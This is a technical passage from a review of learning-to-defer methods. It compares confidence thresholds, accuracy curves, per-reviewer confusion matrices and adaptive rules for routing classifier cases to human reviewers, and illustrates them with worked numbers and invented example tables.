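A reviewer who is perfect on some classes and guesses on the rest gives a learned rule an unusually large opportunity. Suppose that at some level of confidence, the reviewer is right with probability h on half of the cases and l on the other half, and reviews are free. The formula for V, the most that modelling the reviewer can add, is highest when the classifier is exactly as accurate as the reviewer's average. At that point the best confidence rule gains nothing, while a rule that can tell the halves apart gains (h − l)/2 on half of the cases:

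V = (h − l)/4.

For a simulated specialist with accuracies of 100% and 10%, this is 22.5 errors per 100 cases. People labelling CIFAR-10H were right on 97.8% of horses and 91.0% of cats. If half of the images were as easy as horses and half as hard as cats, the maximum would be 1.7 errors per 100. (People also find some photographs harder than others of the same class, which could raise this figure if a rule could detect the difference.)

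The lead with the simulated specialist was 4.8 points, well below the maximum. One reason is that the specialist's accuracy depends on the true class, which the system isn't given in advance. If a network can't distinguish a cat from a dog, it also can't determine whether to send the image to a reviewer who knows only cats.

Both Feedzai papers criticise simulated reviewers whose errors depend on a single feature. Alves and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that such reviewers do not test whether a method can learn varied and subtle expertise. Their standard analysts' errors depend on about twelve features on average, as well as on the program's score. Modelling the analysts' errors worked for those with simpler patterns and failed for the standard ones, which supports the criticism. But these analysts are also simulated, and each one's chance of error follows a fixed formula. Real analysts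 may be harder to predict because they get tired, learn and change their habits.

Some simulations can have the opposite fault of making any kind of deferral look less useful than it is. Researchers train a second classifier to imitate the reviewer, using many of the same features as the first, so the two may agree more than a person and a classifier would.

Simulations also provide far more records. In the comparison by Mozannar and colleagues, the learned rules had about 42,000 training decisions from the simulated specialist but only about 840 human answers for each version of ImageNet-16H. The near-tie on human data could mean that people's errors have little useful structure, or that 840 answers are too few to find it. The hate speech data favour the first explanation, because learned deferral did no better than confidence there even with about 17,000 human answers available.

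That result has weaknesses. The reviewer of each tweet was chosen at random from the annotators whose consensus set the true label. The reviewer's own vote therefore counted towards the label, which makes the reviewer look more accurate. The random choice also mixes many people into one average reviewer, and CIFAR-10H, ImageNet-16H and the X-ray data combine answers from different people too. If one annotator is good at spotting slurs and another at sarcasm, their average may look equally good at both. The human results are therefore good evidence about modelling a changing pool of reviewers, but weak evidence about modelling one specialist with a long record.

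Few public datasets could be used to answer that question. Alves and colleagues found only two that had real answers from several identifiable reviewers and were suitable for training a system to choose between those reviewers. One has 4,374 chest X-rays and 22 readers. The other has 1,471 tweets and 170 annotators, who each labelled about 87 of them. An annotator who is right 90% of the time would make about nine errors, too few to show a reliable pattern.

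## Deferral with a little knowledge of the reviewers

Some methods fall between ignoring the reviewers and training a deferral rule on thousands of their decisions. They use only limited information about how reviewers perform: their average accuracy, a curve of accuracy by classifier score, a table of each person's typical mistakes, or a few dozen decisions from a new reviewer. This information takes far fewer records to gather. In some tests these methods have worked about as well as fully learned deferral, although most of those tests used simulated reviewers.

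### One average

If reviewers are about equally accurate on all cases, the confidence threshold is m − c, where m is their average accuracy, as under Chow's rule. The estimate of m does not have to be very precise, because wrong decisions close to the threshold add little loss. If the estimate is 3 percentage points too high and the system therefore wrongly sends 50 cases in 1,000 to review, the added loss is at most that of 1.5 errors.

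### A curve of accuracy by score

When reviewers' accuracy varies with the classifier's score, the operator can estimate their accuracy at each score. The system then sends reviewers the cases in the score ranges where their accuracy exceeds the classifier's by more than the review cost c. To make this estimate, the operator needs the classifier's score, the reviewer's answer and the true label for each past case.

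The table shows an invented set of 1,000 past X-rays, with 200 in each score range. The score is the classifier's probability that the image is abnormal, and c is 0.03.

| Score | Classifier right | Reviewers right | Advantage in points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 97% | 96% | −1 | Keep |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 78% | 88% | +10 | Pass on |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 55% | 60% | +5 | Pass on |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 76% | 72% | −4 | Keep |
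| 0.9 to 1 | 96% | 95% | −1 | Keep |

Sending the cases in the two chosen ranges to reviewers adds 30 right answers for 400 reviews, a net gain of 18 after review costs. A single confidence threshold cannot select exactly these two ranges, because the classifier is as confident at a score of 0.25 as at 0.75. The threshold must send both the second and fourth ranges or neither, and the net gain is 4 either way.

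Small samples can distort the curve. Suppose that in each range, exactly one of the classifier and the reviewer is right on 20% of cases. With 200 records per range, the estimated advantage has a standard error of about 3 points, so the reviewers' apparent weakness between 0.6 and 0.9 could be due to chance. With 1,000 records per range, the standard error would be 1.4 points.

CoDoC, a system for medical screening, learns from past cases which AI scores should send a case to a clinician. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues presented it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023). In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram and a further step settles disagreements. Compared with that process, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% at the same false-negative rate and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it also did better than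 clinicians alone or AI alone.

Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical because the researchers used past records and no patient's care depended on the system. The 25% reduction also combines the benefit of adding an AI with the benefit of choosing well which cases it decides. A plain confidence threshold might have achieved much of it.

If people see the AI's prediction before they decide, a curve measured without the prediction may be wrong. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) therefore measures how people perform when they do see it, using what it calls a sufficient-statistic approach. The statistic is people's accuracy at each level of the AI's prediction. It is sufficient because a designer can use it to calculate how well a policy will work, without needing a theory of how people form beliefs or decide how hard to try.

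They tested this in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the claims it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its predictions. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases, though it helped much more in the X-ray study by Sun and colleagues. So in this experiment the best policy was confidence-only deferral, and the curve was mainly useful for setting the threshold.

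The curve also accurately predicted people's performance under policies that Agarwal and colleagues had not used to fit it. Their plan for a second round, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants, each judging eight claims under every policy.

Keeping a curve up to date requires some reviews that look unnecessary. Saketos and colleagues prove that any learning algorithm that performs well across all possible settings must keep collecting expert answers even at confidence levels where accepting the model's answer is best. Otherwise, it could not detect if the model were less accurate there than it seems. The number of answers needed at each such level grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, so it only doubles when the total rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

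### Staff changes and pooled curves

When staff change, an accuracy curve for a pool of reviewers changes less than one for a single reviewer. If ten radiologists share the work equally and one who is right on 90% of cases at some score is replaced by one who is right on 80%, the pooled accuracy at that score falls by 1 point. A curve fitted to the departing radiologist alone would overstate the replacement's accuracy at that score by 10 points.

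Replacing a whole team of radiologists tends to change the accuracy of review less than replacing one radiologist who works alone. Suppose individual accuracy at a given score varies with a standard deviation of 6 points. The difference between two randomly chosen radiologists then has a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points. The difference between the averages of two separate teams of nine has a standard deviation a third as large, about 2.8 points.

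Reviewers' specialisms also tend to cancel out in a pool. In the earlier example, where a specialist was replaced by someone with the opposite strengths, the curve would not have changed, because both had the same average accuracy at every confidence level.

This stability depends on new staff resembling the old ones on average. Pooling reviewers does not protect against a change that affects all of them, such as a new screen layout or losing access to patients' notes. It also hides large differences between them.

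*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) illustrates that problem with three simulated reviewers, who are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. One group of cases is split evenly between two classes that the classifier can't tell apart, so the classifier is right on half of them. The average reviewer is right on 58.7%, so a perfectly fitted rule based on the average reviewer defers these cases no matter who is on duty. Letting the classifier decide them only when the worst reviewer is on duty would raise accuracy on this group to (50 + 80 + 95)/3 = 75%.

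### One confusion matrix per reviewer

A confusion matrix counts how often a person gives each answer for each true class. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) uses one matrix per reviewer to choose who should get a deferred case. It decides whether to defer using a conformal set, the list of classes that the classifier cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. If the set contains one class, the system accepts the classifier's answer. If it contains several, the system sends the case to the reviewer best at telling those classes apart.

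To find that reviewer, the system keeps only the part of each matrix where both the true class and the reviewer's answer are in the set. It then calculates the share of right answers in that part, which Bary and colleagues call segregativity. The table gives invented results for two dermatologists who each judged 20 melanomas, 20 moles and 20 keratoses (harmless scaly growths).

| Dermatologist | True class | Said melanoma | Said mole | Said keratosis |
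|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Melanoma | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| A | Mole | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| A | Keratosis | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B | Melanoma | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| B | Mole | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| B | Keratosis | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Reviewer A is more accurate overall, with 46 right out of 60 compared with 41 for reviewer B. But if the conformal set is melanoma and mole, A's segregativity is 26/40, or 65%, and B's is 33/36, or 92%, so the system sends the image to B.

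The calculation slightly overstates B's accuracy. It leaves out the four melanomas and moles that B called keratoses, although B could make the same mistake on the new image. B's actual accuracy on the two classes is 33/40, or 82.5%. This overestimate would matter more for a reviewer who often gave answers outside the set.

Whether the system defers depends only on the classifier's uncertainty, as in confidence-only deferral. Reviewer data affect that decision only through the error rate for the conformal sets, which Bary and colleagues chose to maximize joint accuracy.

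The method was tested on HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 skin images in seven classes, with nine simulated reviewers whose accuracy ranged from 14% to 80%. The method used 840 labels per reviewer: 140 for the confusion matrix and 700 for choosing the error rate and the type of conformal set. The learned methods used 8,000. A hospital could add a new reviewer with only the 140 labels for the confusion matrix.

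The second test used CIFAR-10H, where the matrix method had 1,500 labels per reviewer and the learned methods had 50,000. The table compares the matrix method with the most accurate learned method in each case.

| Images | Network | Matrix method: accuracy | Matrix method: sent to review | Learned: accuracy | Learned: sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | ResNet-18 | 89.6% | 39% | 89.2% | 15% |
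| Skin | VGG-11 | 90.0% | 37% | 90.2% | 12% |
| Skin | DenseNet-161 | 90.8% | 32% | 90.2% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10H | ResNet-18 | 99.2% | 49% | 99.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10H | VGG-11 | 99.5% | 61% | 99.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10H | DenseNet-161 | 99.3% | 64% | 99.6% | 100% |

On the skin images, the matrix method was more accurate than learned deferral with two of the three networks, but it used at least two and a half times as many reviews. In those two cases, it took about 50 extra reviews to remove one error, so learned deferral is the better choice unless preventing an error is worth that many reviews. Bary and colleagues attribute the difference in workload to the classifiers. The learned method trained its classifier for another 50 rounds, which made the classifier alone about 4 to 5 points more accurate. The matrix method might have needed fewer reviews with the same classifier.

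On CIFAR-10H the positions reversed. The learned method was more accurate but sent every photograph to people, and each extra review removed at most 0.01 errors.

Bary and colleagues also found that learned deferral starting from a trained classifier needs about 11,400 to 17,700 labels per reviewer before it reliably beats the matrix method on CIFAR-10H. The version that trains a classifier from scratch needs about 17,200 to 25,900. They calculated their headline saving of 91.3% by comparing 1,500 labels with the low end of the second range. The saving is about 87% against the version that starts from a trained classifier.

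The design of the CIFAR-10H test also favours the matrix method. The human answers cover only the 10,000 test photographs, so the researchers generated answers for the training photographs from people's confusion rates. In the generated answers, a blurred cat is no harder to label than a clear one, so a learned rule could not exploit differences within a class. Bary and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes equal skill across all cases in a class.

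### A few decisions from a new reviewer

Some methods learn from many past reviewers how to adapt to a new one. Tailor and colleagues have a new reviewer first judge a small set of cases with known labels, called a context set. They suggest that a radiologist could read a few old images as a warm-up before a shift. The deferral rule then uses both the new case and the reviewer's answers on the context set.

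One way to use a new reviewer's answers is to start with a rule for the average reviewer and train it a little further on those answers. Another is to use a network that converts the answers into a numerical description of the reviewer, with no further training. A version of this network gives more weight to answers on images similar to the new image, so a reviewer who performs poorly overall can still receive the kinds of cases they judge well.

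The context sets had 50 answers for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and 140 for skin images. Training used ten simulated reviewers, and testing replaced five of them with new ones. On CIFAR-10 and the skin images, each reviewer was always right on one class; on the other classes, they were right with probability p and otherwise guessed. Both ways of adapting beat the average-reviewer rule when reviewers differed most, and their lead narrowed as the reviewers became more alike.

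The largest gains came with implausible reviewers. On CIFAR-10 with p = 0.1, a reviewer is right on 19% of photographs outside their special class and 27% overall. Real people's accuracy on CIFAR-10H varied far less between classes, so they are much closer to the p = 0.95 setting, where adapting to the reviewer helps least.

Fifty answers are also too few to detect such small differences. They cover about five photographs per class. A person who is right on 91% of cats would get all five right 62% of the time, but someone who is right on only 19% of a class would almost never do so.

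If a new reviewer has no context set, the network that describes reviewers keeps nearly 99% of cases for the classifier. Tailor and colleagues consider this safe, but it could cause many errors if the typical reviewer is better than the classifier. They also suggest using the average-reviewer rule until the new reviewer has answered some cases, which avoids this problem.

Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, replace the learned description with an explicit estimate of accuracy for each class. If a reviewer got t of n cases in a class right, the estimate is

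(t + 1)/(n + 2),

which starts at one half and moves towards the observed share as answers accumulate. Five right answers out of five give 0.86, and 50 out of 50 give 0.98. The method also records how uncertain each estimate is. A hospital that already knows that a new radiologist specialises in some condition can start with a higher value for that class.

The deferral rule compares the classifier's outputs with these estimates. It needs reviewers' answers only on their context sets, not on the main training images. On four medical image datasets, Strong and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 28% over earlier methods for reviewers whose skills differed from those in training.

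Strong and colleagues call a deferral rule "expert-agnostic" if it can adapt to any reviewer once it has some of that person's answers. Bary and colleagues use the term similarly, for a system that reviewers can join or leave without retraining. Both methods depend on reviewer data, so the term does not mean that they ignore the reviewer, as confidence-only deferral does.

A later version of Strong and colleagues' paper, *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts*, explains why earlier methods can fail with unfamiliar reviewers. If most reviewers in training were good at identifying melanoma, the network can learn to defer whenever a reviewer has that skill, which fails for a specialist in moles. The new method does not give the deferral rule the names of the classes. It uses information such as the classifier's confidence in its most likely class and the reviewer's estimated skill at that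 class, so renaming the classes cannot change the decision.

Skill at the most likely class is not the same as m(x), because the classifier may be wrong about the class. If pₖ is the probability of class k and aₖ is the reviewer's accuracy on that class, then

m(x) = Σ pₖ aₖ,

assuming equal skill within each class. Suppose an image has a 0.7 probability of being a melanoma and 0.3 of being a mole, and the reviewer recognises 95% of melanomas but only 5% of moles. Then m(x) is 0.665 + 0.015 = 0.68, so the classifier should keep the image despite the reviewer's skill with melanomas.

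Methods that adapt to new reviewers still need a varied group of reviewers for training. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reduces that burden by generating artificial answers for each training reviewer from a few real ones. A deferral model trained on the artificial answers performed nearly as well as one trained on complete records. The method still depends on the few real answers being high-quality.

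Another way to learn about new reviewers is to send them random cases during normal work. The algorithm in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* does this, but it also assigns some cases a random diagnosis. With two diagnoses, three reviewers and 5% of decisions made at random, each reviewer would get 1% of cases at random, and 2% of cases would get a random diagnosis. A hospital would have to limit the random choices to reviewers.

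### Gains from each kind of knowledge

The table lists the reported gains. The first row comes from the comparison described earlier, in which Mozannar and colleagues fitted the threshold for confidence-only deferral to joint accuracy.

| Knowledge of reviewers | Compared with | Reported result | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fitted threshold | Learned deferral | Less than 0.1 points behind on average | Real answers |
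| Curve by score (CoDoC) | Two readers and arbitration | 25% fewer false positives | Real clinicians |
| Confusion matrices | Learned deferral | 0.1 points worse to 0.6 better on skin images, with more reviews | Simulated |
| 50 to 140 answers from a new reviewer | Average-reviewer rule | Clearly better only when reviewers differ greatly | Simulated |

Each row has a different baseline, so the gains cannot be added together. The skin-image results, for example, do not show that matching images to reviewers helped. With ResNet-18, the classifier alone was right on 81.2% of images and the best reviewer on 80.6%. The full system sent 39% of images for review and was right on 89.6% overall. It could have reached that accuracy using only the best reviewer, if that reviewer was right on 80.6% of the images sent for review and the classifier was wrong on about 4.7% of those it kept. That error rate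 is plausible for such a classifier, so most of the gain could have come from deferring uncertain images to one good reviewer.

The identity-free method provides the most direct evidence that knowing about individual reviewers can help when those reviewers are real people. In tests that included human answers to the noisy ImageNet-16H photographs, it consistently handled new reviewers better than earlier adaptive methods did. Each person in that dataset gave about 200 answers across 16 classes, or about 12 per class, so even a rough profile of someone's strengths was useful.
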